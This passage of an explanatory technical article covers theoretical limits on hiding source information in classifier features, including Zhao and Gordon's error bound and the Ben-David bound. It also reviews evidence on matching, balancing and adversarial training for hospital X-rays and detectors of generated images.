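An encoder's features may still contain information about the source even when one source classifier fails to recognise it. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, note that a source classifier of limited capacity can only approximately enforce independence between the features and the source. After training, a developer should therefore freeze the encoder and test whether a new, stronger classifier can recognise the source.

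### Why hiding the source can cause errors

Removing all source information makes some errors unavoidable when label rates differ between sources. In the example with hospitals A and B, a model whose answers are independent of the hospital must diagnose the disease in the same share of images, q, at both.

At A, 90% of the patients are ill but the model diagnoses only a share q, so it makes errors on at least 0.9 − q of the images. At B, only 10% are ill, so it makes errors on at least q − 0.1. The average error over the two hospitals is therefore at least

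[(0.9 − q) + (q − 0.1)]/2 = 40%

If q is below 0.1 or above 0.9, the error is even higher. This limit holds however good the features are. A perfect detector would diagnose the disease in 90% of A's images and 10% of B's, so its answers would be correlated with the hospital, which full independence forbids. The highest accuracy possible under full independence is 60%, whereas the earlier shortcut model, which used no sign of the disease, reached 78% in this pool.

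Zhao and Gordon prove the general result that the error rates in two groups add up to at least the difference between their label rates. They wrote about fairness between groups of people, but the proof also applies to hospitals or datasets. Partial independence lowers this limit. If the model may diagnose the disease 40 percentage points more often at A than at B, the same argument gives an average error of at least (0.8 − 0.4)/2 = 20%. In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) derive a different limit. It guarantees an average error of only about 13% in the hospital example, so Zhao and Gordon's result is much more informative here.

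One way to avoid the problem is to balance the labels first, because the limit disappears when both sources have the same disease rate. Another is to hide the source only within each label, so that the features of A's ill patients resemble those of B's ill patients, and likewise for the healthy ones. A perfect detector meets this condition because it gives one answer for all ill patients and another for all healthy ones. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) makes a similar point about requiring equal error rates instead of equal rates of positive answers.

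Matching features within each label requires labels, or good estimates of them, from both sources. Without them, a developer can match only the overall feature distributions. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls methods that do this while minimising training error "fundamentally flawed" when label rates differ between the sources.

### The Ben-David bound

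Ganin and colleagues based their method on an error bound by Ben-David and co-workers. For a classifier chosen from a given family, such as all linear classifiers, and leaving out a term for sampling error, it says

error on new data ≤ error on training data + D + J

Two classifiers in the family may disagree at different rates on the training data and the new data, and D is the largest such difference for any pair. J is the lowest sum of errors on the two datasets that any single classifier in the family can reach. If the training error is 5%, D is 0.10 and J is 0.02, the error on the new data is at most 17%.

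The error rate ε of a source classifier gives a rough estimate of the distance between the datasets. Ganin and colleagues calculate it as 2(1 − 2ε), which runs from 0 at chance level to 2 for perfect recognition. An accuracy of 85% gives 1.4, and half of that, 0.7, is the lower bound on total variation distance that the same accuracy implies. Adversarial training is meant to bring this estimate towards zero.

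The bound gives only a maximum error, so a model may still work well when D is large. For example, two datasets may differ completely in image width while the same visible features identify cats in both. A model may also fail when D is small, because J may be large. A developer cannot measure J without labels for the new data, and making the two datasets' features more alike can increase it.

Zhao and colleagues show this with an example in which each image is a single number. In the training data, the numbers lie between −1 and 0, and those above −0.5 are positive. In the new data, they lie between 1 and 2, and those below 1.5 are positive. The rule "positive between −0.5 and 1.5" is right on both, so J is zero. Suppose an encoder then adds 1 to the training numbers and subtracts 1 from the new ones. Both datasets now fill the range from 0 to 1 evenly, so no source classifier can tell them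 apart. But the upper half is positive in the training data and the lower half in the new data. Any rule that is right about a number in one dataset is wrong about the same number in the other, so the two error rates add up to 100%, and a model with no errors on the training data would be wrong about every new example.

Both datasets in this example are half positive, so a difference in label rates can't explain the failure. A similar failure could occur with X-rays if two hospitals stored brightness in opposite ways and an encoder discarded the information about which convention each image used.

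### Accuracy on unseen sources

Matching compression and size has the clearest support. Grommelt and colleagues trained detectors on images from one of three generators and averaged their accuracy over the test sets of all eight:

| Network | Original training data | Compression and size matched |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 71.7% | 82.7% |
| Swin-T | 74.1% | 85.8% |

Accuracy rose by 11 to 12 points although the training sets shrank from about 320,000 images to 75,000. Matching compression alone improved accuracy on other generators only slightly, so most of the 11-point gain came from the later steps, which matched image sizes, changed the cropping and balanced the content. The experiment does not separate the effects of these three changes. Matching compression did make the detectors more robust, raising average accuracy from 53.9% to 67.2% on test images compressed at quality 95.

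Accuracy did not improve everywhere. Detectors trained on Stable Diffusion lost about 7 points on Wukong, another generator that produces images of 512 × 512 pixels. Grommelt and colleagues take this as a sign that the shared image size had inflated the earlier score, which is plausible.

The test also covers new generators but not new sources of photographs, since the natural images always came from ImageNet. Stable Diffusion's training images came from LAION, and Grommelt and colleagues warn that a detector might learn to distinguish LAION's style from ImageNet's, which would be classifying datasets instead of detecting generated images. They recommend training a detector on the same natural images that the generator was trained on.

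The evidence for balancing is weaker. In the pneumonia experiments by Zech and colleagues, it was uncertain whether training on data with equal disease rates across hospitals improved performance at a third hospital.

Results for adversarial training are mixed. Ganin and colleagues reported large improvements on several standard benchmarks, but the method failed when they moved from MNIST's handwritten digits to SVHN's house numbers. Zhao and colleagues later tracked the method's accuracy during training on four pairs of digit datasets. Accuracy on the new dataset rose in fewer than ten iterations, then gradually declined while accuracy on the training dataset kept improving. They attribute the decline to digits occurring at different rates in the two datasets, which fits their theory, although other differences between the datasets could also contribute. A developer without labels from the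 new source would not see the decline or know when to stop training.

The two 2026 studies add little on this question. Mandala tested the detector on two outside datasets but did not compare versions trained with and without a correction. Singh and colleagues have not yet run their re-encoding test. None of these studies compares matching, balancing and adversarial training on the same unseen source.
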